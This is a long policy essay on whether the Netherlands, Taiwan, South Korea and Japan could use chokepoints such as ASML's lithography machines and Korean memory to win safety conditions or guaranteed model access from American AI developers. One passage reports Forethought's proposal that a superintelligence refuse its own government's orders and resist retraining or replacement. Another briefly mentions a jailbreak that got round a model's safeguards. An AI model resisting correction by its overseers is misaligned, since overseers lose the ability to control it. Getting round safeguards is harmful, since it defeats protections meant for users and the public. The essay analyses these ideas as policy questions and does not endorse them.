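To explain this result, Dylan turns to Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. In *States and Markets* (1988) she defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A state with this power has already shaped the choices open to everyone else, so it does not need to win every negotiation. One form is power over production, the ability to decide who makes what, by what means and for what reward. Strange thought that information-rich work gave more of this power, since it determines what others can make later in the chain. In the chip industry that work includes chip design, which American firms dominate.

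ASML, for example, owes its monopoly on EUV lithography machines partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel organised a consortium to continue it. ASML joined in 1999 by merging its own European consortium with Intel's, and received a licence to make the machines, while trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company.

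ASML still relies on American technology, including the light source from San Diego, inspection tools from a subsidiary in San Jose, and chips that American companies design with American software. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. Joris Teer of the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, also points to ASML's significant production in the United States. CEPA's *Dutch dilemma* reports that Washington has claimed the authority to restrict exports of American components to the Netherlands.

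This explains why a chokepoint that works against one country can fail against another. CSIS judged that the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints over China were even stronger than the American ones. The United States can stop ASML from building a machine by withholding the light source, but China cannot.

### When the customer is American

In the China dispute, Washington wanted the Dutch to stop certain sales, which would continue if the Dutch did nothing. A safety condition would reverse these positions. The Dutch would have to interrupt a trade that both sides value, and Washington would only have to wait for the interruption to hurt the Dutch.

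The reversal does help the Dutch in one respect, though. Washington can use the FDPR to forbid ASML to sell a machine, but not to make the Dutch government license a sale. In October 2023 Washington wanted fewer Dutch machines to reach China and could block the sales itself. To get more machines to TSMC, it would have to persuade the Dutch, or punish them until they gave in. The study's main example of American power would therefore not apply directly here.

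ASML would also be in a stronger position than in that dispute, because a safety condition on the most advanced AI chips would concern EUV machines, for which it has no rival. That meets the first of Dylan's three requirements, that the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.

The second requirement, that the leading power must lose more than the middle power, depends on how one measures loss. By van Veen's figures, the American economy was about 23 times the size of the Dutch economy in 2020. A loss of $10 billion would have been about 1.1% of Dutch output and 0.05% of American output. If harm depends on the share of national income lost, the United States would have to lose 23 times as much money to be harmed equally. A long interruption in new chip factories might cost that much, but the Dutch would start losing money with the first cancelled delivery. Many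 firms besides ASML would lose business, since it spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

The Dutch could reduce the loss by refusing only selected buyers, since ASML had a waiting list of about two years in early 2023, according to Fortune. But TSMC is ASML's largest customer and the one that matters most for American AI. Refusing a minor customer would lose the Dutch little revenue but would barely affect American AI laboratories. guywj points out that ASML improves its machines with data from its leading customers, so cutting one off would also, over time, weaken the technology that makes ASML hard to replace.

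The third requirement, that the Dutch withstand American escalation for long enough to matter, is the hardest to meet. The most obvious American response, stopping parts for ASML, would partly backfire because TSMC would then receive no new EUV machines from anyone. Dylan calls the result "mutually assured destruction at best". But Washington could choose a response less harmful to itself. China provided 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, or more than €10 billion, and the FDPR would let Washington block much of that business without delaying any machines for TSMC. Washington could also retaliate in finance or security, where the Netherlands has little to withhold in return. R would therefore be large in the inequality for a credible threat, however carefully The Hague designed its condition.

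A modest demand, such as admitting outside evaluators, would at least keep C small in the other inequality. A public deadline would also force American officials to consider a possibility that had not worried them in the China dispute, but it would give Washington time to threaten the Dutch first.

One interviewee thought that weaponising ASML would require a willingness to take risks that the Dutch "have not been prepared to show". Their conduct since then supports this. In January 2026, when President Trump was demanding Greenland from Denmark, the Dutch foreign minister, David van Weel, said Europe must defend its "red lines" but avoid a damaging trade war with the United States, as DutchNews' *Van Weel* (2026) reported. If the Dutch government is this wary of a trade war when an ally's territory is at stake, it is unlikely to start one over the testing of AI models.

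Dylan's interviews cover only the Biden years, and the restraint described by the officials he interviewed came largely from Biden's attachment to alliances. Even so, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The Dutch have so far responded to a harsher administration with more lobbying. In June 2026 a Dutch minister met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress to argue against the MATCH Act, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

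### Whether being indispensable is leverage in itself

Wim Casteels, a lecturer in Antwerp, reaches much the same conclusion as Dylan, though his argument does not rest on interviews. In Tech Policy Press he argues that the market, the technology and the law all favour Washington. Europe accounted for less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion, the company's machines depend on foreign components, and American law has a reach abroad that Dutch law cannot match. He adds that the Netherlands has restrained ASML only under American pressure.

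His argument from technology is the most convincing of these. The market figures support both sides, because although a company that sells almost everything abroad has no home market to fall back on, its government can use export controls on almost everything it sells. Most of those customers are in Asia, so the market is less clearly "on the other side of the Atlantic" than he claims. Forbidding a sale is also legally different from compelling one, which limits what American rules could achieve against a Dutch refusal.

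Casteels was replying in part to Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, who set out the opposing view in Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026). They think the EU should stop trying to make every kind of chip at home and instead control things other countries cannot do without. In their view, such control gives Europe influence whenever another power needs its cooperation, as Washington does for its controls on China. It also lets Europe threaten retaliation if other countries use their own chokepoints against it, and gives those countries a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

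The China talks at least partly support the claim about cooperation, since Washington needed the Dutch, spent months persuading them and accepted some costs to its own firms. The claim about retaliation has less support, since the former American officials did not worry about it. Even if all of these benefits are real, a safety condition might not be workable, because a country that is too useful to ignore may still be unable to dictate how another country's companies develop their products.

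A case that Bruegel cites shows that withholding supply can change a government's decision, but also that the Dutch are in a weak position to try it. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. Beijing responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips that Chinese plants had cut and packaged. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch suspended their intervention. China could bear a long dispute more easily than the Netherlands could, and so could the United States in a dispute over AI.

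Casteels accepts that American dependence on Dutch cooperation could be leverage, but objects that Poitiers and Schenk confuse Europe with the Netherlands. National governments control export licensing, and Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time. This criticism is only partly fair, because Poitiers and Schenk acknowledge the problem and want to solve it. Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, writes that the Dutch government alone decides whether to restrict ASML and alone faces the retaliation. Moving the decision to the EU would spread the damage across member states. He and Poitiers suggest a compromise modelled on the EU's screening of foreign investment, in which national governments would still decide but would share information, consult each other and receive the Commission's opinion.

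Such a system might have helped the Dutch in 2023, but other members had little reason to use it. Van Veen argues that the Netherlands was isolated because other EU countries had no company like ASML to protect and could avoid angering China by staying out. According to the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, the largest members cared more about what American subsidies would do to their car industries, and saw ASML as something to trade for relief. Consultation also leaves the final decision with the Dutch government, which would therefore still face much of the American pressure.

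The more usable part of the Bruegel argument may be the influence that allies gain from Washington's own requests. The next time Washington wants tighter controls on China, the Dutch could ask for commitments from American laboratories in return, without holding back any machines from American suppliers. They know Washington values their agreement, but they can ask for only so much, because Washington can impose many of the same controls alone through the FDPR. Their agreement is valuable to the extent that it spares Washington the consequences of doing so, which are damaged alliances and foreign companies that learn to build without American parts. The officials Dylan interviewed were willing to wait about a year to avoid those consequences.

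## The case for bargaining over access to American models instead

Washington wants its allies' help in keeping advanced chips from China. Some writers think the allies should ask in return for guaranteed access to the most capable American AI, rather than for safer models. Their companies, public services and armed forces could then keep using it on roughly the terms Americans get. But using their leverage over chips to get this guarantee would leave the allies less to bargain with if they later wanted a safety condition.

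### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, published a detailed version of this plan in May 2026. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first, which it says could leave the United States producing, for example, 99% of world output. It considers the outcome of the contest between the United States and China uncertain, and thinks democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, should help the United States. In return, they should insist on access to the most capable AI models and to new technology, including weapons. Forethought does not advise them to build such models themselves because it doubts they could catch up.

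Access alone might be enough to keep these countries rich. A model produces little value until somebody combines it with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought hopes that competition will limit what AI companies charge, so that the owners of these other assets keep most of the gains. How much foreigners receive depends heavily on whether that happens. Suppose, for illustration, that people outside the United States receive 60% of whatever the AI companies do not keep. If the companies, all of them American, keep 20% of the gains, foreigners get 48% of the total (0.8 × 0.6). If the companies keep 80%, foreigners get 12%.

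Allies could make themselves harder to cut off from American models. They could host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Hosting would also strengthen those companies in disputes with their own government. Allies could buy large stakes in the companies once they sell shares to the public. They could support American foreign policy, so that Washington would benefit from keeping them strong. They could also use so much American AI that the companies would lose a lot of revenue by leaving.

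However, a country that runs its hospitals and factories on an American model is a better customer but also has more to lose if the model stops working. The company would lose one market among many, and Washington would lose even less. Heavy use therefore gives an ally more leverage over an AI company than over Washington.

Forethought also says that if Washington refused the allies its best models and China offered its own, the allies should be willing to switch to China's models, and ultimately to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It concedes that politicians are nowhere near discussing this.

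Such a threat would be harder to carry out than a refusal to license sales to American customers, because Washington could use the FDPR to block ASML's sales to China. Taiwan could hardly threaten to supply a government that claims the island as its own territory. China may be more useful to the allies as a source of models than as a customer for chips. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that such near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain. An ally with a decent fallback can hold out for better American terms without changing sides.

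Even a fair bargain might not last. The allies would supply chips now in exchange for access later, and by then the United States might have superintelligence and no longer need them. Forethought's remedy is a "kill switch" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It expects governments to consider this only much later, once they have understood what is at stake. But destroying the data centres would be an attack on the country that defends most of these allies, so the harm from retaliation, R, would be about as large as it could get. Washington would have little reason to believe the threat, or to let its allies acquire the means to carry it out.

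### What Forethought would ask for later

The allies would demand a pause or slower development only at the plan's second stage, when the United States looks set to dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, because a pause would have major drawbacks if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and it also expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually anyway. So the allies would also demand that American superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

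Forethought says it is unsure whether this would work. At best, the United States would gain other countries' cooperation and give up little, because seizing those countries is not an important goal for it. At worst, the promise would bind only if no future American government could retrain the AI, replace it, pass a law to get round it or bomb the computers running it, so Washington would have to hand over military and political power for good. The allies could not verify this by inspecting how a laboratory had trained the model, because they would need to know whether people could still overpower it. Forethought compares judging that to predicting who would win a civil war. It considers a gradual hand-over more realistic. Another version of the essay suggests a promise lasting only two years, to cover a period when AI might improve mainly through software and control over chips would matter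 less.

The order of the demands is a weakness in the plan. Forethought warns that the allies will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, yet it has them ask for access first and a slowdown later. By then they would also have promised to keep supplying chips, so withholding chips over safety would break the bargain and endanger their access. Forethought partly addresses this by urging allies to make smaller requests from the start, such as asking how the American government's AI systems are supposed to behave and arguing that military AI should obey international law, but neither request would change how laboratories test their models.

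One reader had a more basic objection. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to reliably pursue what people intend, so this reader thought it pointless to accept a higher risk of failure to give some countries a larger share of the benefits. Forethought's own list of drawbacks partly supports this, since it includes races to build dangerous technology and the possibility that alerting middle powers to superintelligence would bring it sooner. But the essay also lists allied pressure for a slowdown among the benefits. The risk also depends heavily on how the allies obtain access, since paying to use an existing model probably adds less to it than building enormous data centres to earn the right to use one.

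### Why access may be easier to win than safety

Providing access would usually burden the target less than meeting a safety condition. AI companies want foreign customers, so C in the first inequality is small unless computing power is so scarce that serving a Dutch hospital means turning away an American one. Allies could also detect a broken promise of access more easily. A hospital would know within minutes that its model had stopped working, whereas a foreign government may never learn that an AI company skipped a safety test.

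Governments also have a selfish reason to prefer bargaining for access. An ally that wins access keeps the benefit, while safer American models protect every country, including those that risked nothing to get them. V, the value to a government of carrying out its threat, is therefore likely to be larger when it demands access than when it demands safety, unless the government is very worried about a catastrophe.

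An ally could combine the two aims by asking for access to a model before its release so its own experts could test it. The UK AI Security Institute already does some of this. It helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Britain has no chokepoint comparable to ASML, so the institute probably got this role because its testers are skilled.

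### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic published that statement on 12 June 2026, after receiving an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, Brookings explains, it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Later accounts often describe the episode as a ban on Europeans or non-Americans. The order did apply only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too.

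The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It thought applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its account can't be checked against the letter. The government later lifted the controls.

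The suspension strengthens the case for seeking guarantees because it showed how quickly Washington can take a model away. It also showed that a contract with an AI company is not enough. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and still had to stop, so a useful guarantee would have to bind the American government. But a strict guarantee could make it harder to recall a model that really was dangerous. Allies that cared about safety would have to allow an exception for recalls, and Washington could then invoke it whenever it wanted to pressure them.

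### A coalition that bargains or one that builds

In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the investor Judith Dada and several others, including Juijn and van Baarsen of *Europe 2031*, took the order as a sign that Europe must negotiate for access. They propose a coalition that would pool Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise in AI security. They argue that any one of these is fragile leverage on its own, because new technology could make it redundant and American strength might outweigh it anyway.

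Dada also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 20% within five years. American companies would build many of the data centres in return for firm access agreements. If the world's total doubled every year, Europe's would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, or 128-fold over the five years. Dada admits that chips are so scarce that American buyers with confirmed orders get them first. Europe would therefore need considerable American cooperation to acquire the computing power it hoped to bargain with.

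Dada insists that none of this should come at the expense of AI safety, and argues that a weak Europe could do little to keep AI safe. Juijn and colleagues more explicitly treat access and safety as a choice, writing that such a coalition could use its joint leverage to secure access "or to demand safer, more reliable models". If the coalition demanded both, Washington could grant access, the smaller concession, and then see whether the members would still risk a dispute over safety.

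Brookings also worries about dependence but opposes using chip supply as leverage, because this would invite a confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries would build their own capacity in selected parts of the AI industry and rely on American suppliers for the rest. It thinks their best opportunity is in AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments could provide much of the demand, since EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year.

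This would give the allies a better fallback without threatening anyone, though Brookings thinks Washington might still retaliate. It would also be slow and expensive. Brookings estimates it would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. The EU's first large AI computing centres under its current programme should open around mid-2028. In the meantime, the allies would still depend on American models for the most demanding work.

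### How ASML becomes a target in *Europe 2031*

In the scenario *Europe 2031*, Washington makes the Dutch stop selling ASML's older machines to China in 2028. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later the United States begins rationing frontier AI by country and halves the computing power that most of Europe can rent from American cloud companies. The EU votes on using its strongest trade weapon but falls short of the required majority.

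In Juijn and colleagues' final chapter, set in 2031, the American vice-president proposes putting ASML into a joint Dutch-American holding company. Washington would have the controlling vote on its exports, customers and technology transfers. Europeans would receive cash payments from American AI profits, perhaps €100 a person each year at first. When the Dutch, German and French leaders decline, Washington threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI. China warns of restrictions on its exports of metals and robots if the Dutch sign. The chapter ends before Europe's leaders decide.

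ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines at this point, but its monopoly no longer protects Europe. The United States has used Taiwanese partners to stockpile enough machines and maintenance knowledge to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without American AI. The stockpile has reduced D, the American loss from being denied supplies, while European dependence has increased R. Washington still wants control of ASML to keep it from China, but Europe can no longer hurt the United States much by refusing. This argument depends heavily on the stockpile, and hands-on maintenance skills may be harder to store than machines.

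One reader blamed the scenario's ending on its assumption that AI is a race with a single ranking. Under that assumption, the company that both rivals need becomes something for Washington to seize, when it might have been Europe's best source of leverage. But the scenario does not rule out using leverage for safety. In the epilogue, a former Commission official says that with real leverage Europe might have forced the United States and China to slow down, or at least to talk to each other.

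The scenario gained attention partly because the order against Fable 5 came within days of its release. Schaefer (2026) pointed out in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the scenario did not have Washington blocking a frontier model from Europe until 2029. The resemblance is only partial, because the real suspension also affected Americans and did not last.

Several critics told Schaefer that the authors had drawn the wrong lessons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought Europe should avoid copying America's huge autonomous models because of the safety consequences. The authors answer that Europe must compete at the frontier if it wants safer AI. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe argued that spending public money on data centres with American partners would create a false sense of security. He would rather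 strengthen lithography, chip packaging and specialised AI models.

Jo Caudron, who writes about technology and geopolitics, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that the security might be false because American companies remain subject to American law even when their computers are in Europe. They therefore cannot guarantee access against their government's wishes. The June order supports his argument. Juijn's reply to such criticism was that few European firms can build data centres on the necessary scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American ones on its soil. That threat would be useful mainly as a deterrent, because carrying it out would also switch off services that Europeans use. It is still more believable than Forethought's kill switch, because a government can cut the power on its own territory without attacking another country.

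Caudron also questions whether access to the newest models is worth much. He argues that last year's models can handle most everyday work and that countries can run open-weight ones themselves. If he is right, allies would waste their chip leverage by using it to get access. His argument is persuasive for translation and office work but less so for cyber-defence, where an attacker may have a newer model than the defender. *Europe 2031* describes a wave of ransomware that hits organisations using weaker European systems, but the attack is fictional and so isn't evidence of how large the disadvantage would be.

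In *Running the Wrong Race*, Eric Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, objects that Juijn and colleagues leave Europe to choose between competing on American terms and becoming irrelevant. He would have groups of EU members develop whatever they do best and others cannot readily replace, including semiconductors and industrial AI. His model is the European Space Agency, whose members share some commitments but choose which optional programmes to join. Juijn and colleagues also believe that leverage comes from being indispensable, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much frontier computing power Europe needs.

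### What allied governments have asked for

The Netherlands has so far asked Washington mainly to leave its companies free to sell. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the MATCH Act during a visit to Washington in June 2026. On the same visit, he announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica, a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. In a statement quoted in IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), he justified the decision by its benefits for the Dutch economy, trading position and economic security. He did not mention safety tests or access to American models, although the order against Fable 5 was less than two weeks old.

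Japan and South Korea had already joined. The European Commission, Germany and Greece joined at about the same time as the Dutch, after France had initially opposed the EU joining. By September, Brookings counted 24 signatories. The declaration is not binding and, according to IO+, places no direct financial obligations on the Netherlands. It therefore cannot guarantee anyone access to American AI. The allies have sided with the United States, as Forethought advised, but the declaration does not secure the reward Forethought told them to demand.

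Washington may also want to limit what else the members can join. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, from the State Department to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI. Under the draft, they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover the coalition that Dada proposes. Reuters could not confirm whether the State Department would send the letter.

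Japan and South Korea are also supporting AI models of their own. A Japanese government agency selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop models for robots and industry. In South Korea, consortia are competing for public support. The country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. These projects could eventually make both countries less dependent on American models, but not on American chips. Noetra, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

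ASML has pushed for lighter AI regulation. In July 2025 it joined Airbus, the French AI developer Mistral and other European companies in an open letter asking the European Commission to delay important parts of the EU's AI Act by two years. If the Dutch government wanted ASML to help impose safety rules on American laboratories, it would need the cooperation of a company that had asked for AI rules in Europe to be delayed.

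Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has shown more interest in restraint. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to her September 2026 pledge on AI, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe. ASML's machines are one of the few ways Europe might influence those developers, but the Dutch government, which licenses their export, has used its talks in Washington to protect ASML's sales.

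## How soon withheld supply would slow American AI developers

If the Dutch government stopped exports of ASML's machines, American laboratories would keep running their existing accelerators and receiving new servers with chips that TSMC had made months earlier. An ally that withholds supply starts losing sales at once, but the laboratories run short only when the goods already on their way run out. A long delay makes D, the target's loss in the first inequality, look distant and uncertain. It also lengthens the time the ally must endure retaliation before the cutoff harms the target.

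The delay depends on stocks, the amounts that already exist, such as the accelerators in American data centres, and on flows, the amounts added over a period, such as the accelerators Nvidia sells in a quarter. Suppliers control the flow. If a supplier early in the chain refuses to sell, a laboratory won't notice until every later stock has been used up.

### Chips that have already arrived

The largest stock is the hardware already installed in the United States, which the allies can no longer withhold. Aqib Zakaria of the podcast ChinaTalk estimated in October 2026 that the country had computing power equal to more than 30 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. His guest Nick Brown, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, pointed out that an exporter loses its leverage over a chip by selling it but keeps its leverage over production. He was talking about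 American chips sold to China, but the same applies to Korean memory in American data centres.

Developers would still suffer because they plan on rapid growth. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI chips*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI. If the flow of new chips stopped completely, a developer that had planned to grow at that steady rate would have 21% less capacity than planned after three months, 38% less after six months and 62% less after a year. Capacity for running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold over the same year, so a year's halt would leave developers with 78% less of that capacity than planned.

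The laboratories could postpone the shortage by taking computing power from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of 16 million running worldwide. With 4 million, they could have doubled their supply by renting a third of the rest, which would have replaced about nine months of growth. They would have been very unlikely to get that much, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies need chips for their own models. But if computing time were scarce, cloud companies would probably favour the customers willing to pay most.

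A smaller stock consists of chips that Nvidia and others have sold but nobody has switched on yet. Epoch AI's estimate assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, so the equivalent of another 4 million H100s was awaiting use at the end of 2025. There is probably little else in reserve. American hyperscalers complain of too little computing power and face growing backlogs in their chip orders, as the think tank IFP notes, so they have no reason to leave finished chips unused.

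### What a ban on new ASML machines would do

By the summer of 2026 ASML had made 340 EUV machines and customers had retired 26, according to an Economist article that News.at published in German. Dylan puts production at about 70 a year, which would enlarge the remaining fleet of 314 by 22% in a year.

ASML's figures are close to this. The company shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 machines for 2026 and planned to add 30% in 2027, with perhaps another 30% in 2028. If half of the 65 shipped after the summer count, the fleet would be about 346 machines at the end of 2026. The 85 machines planned for 2027 would then add 25%.

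A model due in early 2027 will also be faster, processing 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If the machines now in use average 180 an hour, an illustrative assumption, adding 85 of the new model would raise the fleet's capacity by 35%. ASML also sells upgrades for old machines, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects these to relieve part of the present shortage, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). A ban that covered only new machines would let customers keep expanding capacity by upgrading old ones.

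A ban starting in January 2027 would hold back about seven new machines a month, or 2% of the fleet, without reducing existing output. Suppose a factory takes six months to bring a new machine into production, three months to turn a blank wafer into logic chips and one month to package them. With Epoch AI's figure of three months between sale and use, the first missing machine would affect a laboratory after 13 months, and the loss would still be tiny by then.

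Even then, other chip buyers might run short before the laboratories did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, personal computers and other products, and AI companies could outbid many of those buyers. If the four designers started from 11% and needed 2.5 times as many wafers each year, they would need all of a fixed supply after 2.4 years. The period could be shorter because their share has probably risen since, or longer because each generation of chips gets more computing power out of a wafer.

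The ban would probably affect memory sooner. The same four companies used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025, so they could get little more by outbidding other buyers. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the EUV machines. Without those machines, a memory shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027 could last much longer. Memory makers could switch some production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but phone and computer makers would then get less DRAM.

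A Dutch export ban would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States. They accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 13% for the United States. The Dutch would be asking two other potential coalition members to give up their new factories for a year or more before any American AI developer ran short of chips. ASML would also lose substantial revenue, since it earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in that quarter.

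### Withdrawing ASML's engineers and parts

Refusing to service machines would affect the existing fleet as well as its growth. ASML employs about 10,000 people in customer support, and a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*. ASML's engineers also install the parts it supplies. Even with that help, the newest machines, known as High-NA, are available only a little under 90% of the time.

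It is much less clear how fast the machines would fail without servicing. When Washington tried to stop the servicing of advanced tools in China, Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* predicted that the tools would eventually become useless but did not say when. Still, a rough rate is enough to compare withdrawing service with banning new machines. The ban would withhold new machines equal to 2% of the fleet each month, so withdrawing service would reduce output by more if it disabled more than 2% of the machines a month. If 2% of the remaining machines failed each month, the fleet would lose 22% of its output in a year, and if 10% failed, it would lose 72%.

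Spare parts would delay the first failures. The laser-maker TRUMPF says its electronics division stores parts for service visits on site and runs a warehouse near ASML. But customers send broken TRUMPF generators to the company's service centres, so a factory could not make all the repairs itself. ASML also has EUV support staff in the United States, including a team in Chandler, Arizona, according to its *Our business strategy*. Even if those engineers ignored a Dutch order to stop work, they would still need parts from abroad.

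Washington sees the value of using this tool against China. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for the hundreds of DUV machines already there, as Mint explains. The Dutch would have trouble targeting American laboratories in the same way. Those laboratories get most of their chips from Taiwan, so withdrawing engineers from American factories would spare the allies but hardly affect the laboratories. Withdrawing engineers from Taiwan would harm them, but only after it had harmed TSMC and its other customers.

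### Halting packaging, wafers or memory

Taiwan and South Korea could cause a shortage much faster because there are fewer stocks in the supply chain between them and the laboratories. The table below shows how long it would take for a laboratory to have fewer chips than planned, using the same assumed production times as the ASML example. It leaves out the materials and memory that factories hold in reserve, which would lengthen the delays.

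| What stops | Delay before a shortfall | What laboratories would lose | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 3 months | About 90% of new accelerators | Few buyers outside AI |
| South Korean HBM | 4 months | About 83% of the memory for new accelerators | Few buyers outside AI |
| TSMC's processing of new wafers | 7 months | Most new accelerators | Phone and computer makers, unless TSMC refused only AI designers |
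| Japanese photoresist | 7 months | New chips that depend on it | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea |
| ASML's servicing | 7 months after machines begin to fail | An unknown share of new chips, rising over time | TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and their customers |
| ASML's new EUV machines | 13 months | Part of the growth in new chips | The same companies |

Withholding packaging would slow American AI developers soonest and target them most precisely. The four American designers take roughly 80–85% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, so most of the harm from stopping it would fall on the intended companies. Stopping all of TSMC's advanced wafers would interrupt supply to far more customers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

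A general halt in Taiwan's chip supply would cause damage well beyond American AI developers. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives found no good short-term options for responding to a disruption of chip supplies after a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. China would fare worse, according to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Taiwan could hardly use a general halt to bargain over AI safety without angering both countries.

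South Korean memory is the most promising chokepoint in 2026. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, so Micron could not replace SK hynix and Samsung. If those two stopped selling, American designers would have 17% of the present supply. They could stretch it by putting less memory in each accelerator. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice the 141 in its older H200, so returning to the lower amount would let Nvidia build roughly twice as many chips from the same memory. That would still be only about a third of current production, and the chips would be worse.

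The South Korean government could also have both companies put a chip designer's orders behind those of other customers instead of halting sales. But the memory would then go to the designer's competitors, which also supply American laboratories, so total American computing power might barely change.

### What factories in the United States could replace

If AI chip designers use about 11% of the most advanced wafers, American factories could supply the laboratories with logic chips using the same share of the world's capacity, provided that they gave all of it to AI. They would not have to replace what Taiwan makes for phones and personal computers. The capacity required would grow, however, if AI takes a larger share of advanced wafers, as Epoch AI expects it to when Nvidia and others adopt newer production processes.

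Progress towards replacing foreign chip supply with American production has been slow. The commentary *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* welcomed the start of production at one TSMC factory in Arizona but expected it to take a long time before the site could replace manufacturing in Taiwan. It cites problems with training, permits and the supply chain, which money alone may not solve quickly. ASML's sales roughly indicate where chipmakers are investing. In the third quarter of 2026, they spent almost five euros on its equipment for Taiwan and South Korea for every euro they spent on its equipment for American factories. Intel is furthest ahead with High-NA machines and has exposed more than a million wafers on them, but it does not plan to use them for its next major production process until 2028.

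These factories would protect the United States much better against a cutoff by Taiwan than against one by the Netherlands. A TSMC, Samsung or Intel plant on American soil still needs ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips, along with the people and parts that keep those machines running. A logic chip made in Arizona also needs HBM and advanced packaging to become an accelerator. AI already uses almost all the world's HBM, so American buyers could divert little from other uses. Micron, the only American supplier of HBM, also buys EUV machines from ASML.

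American work on EUV light sources will not soon end American chipmakers' dependence on ASML. The United States has much of the relevant skill through Cymer, but an EUV machine also needs the German mirrors, the mechanism that positions the wafer and the software that controls the whole machine. A better American light source would give Washington more leverage over ASML, but American chipmakers would still have no other supplier of the machines.

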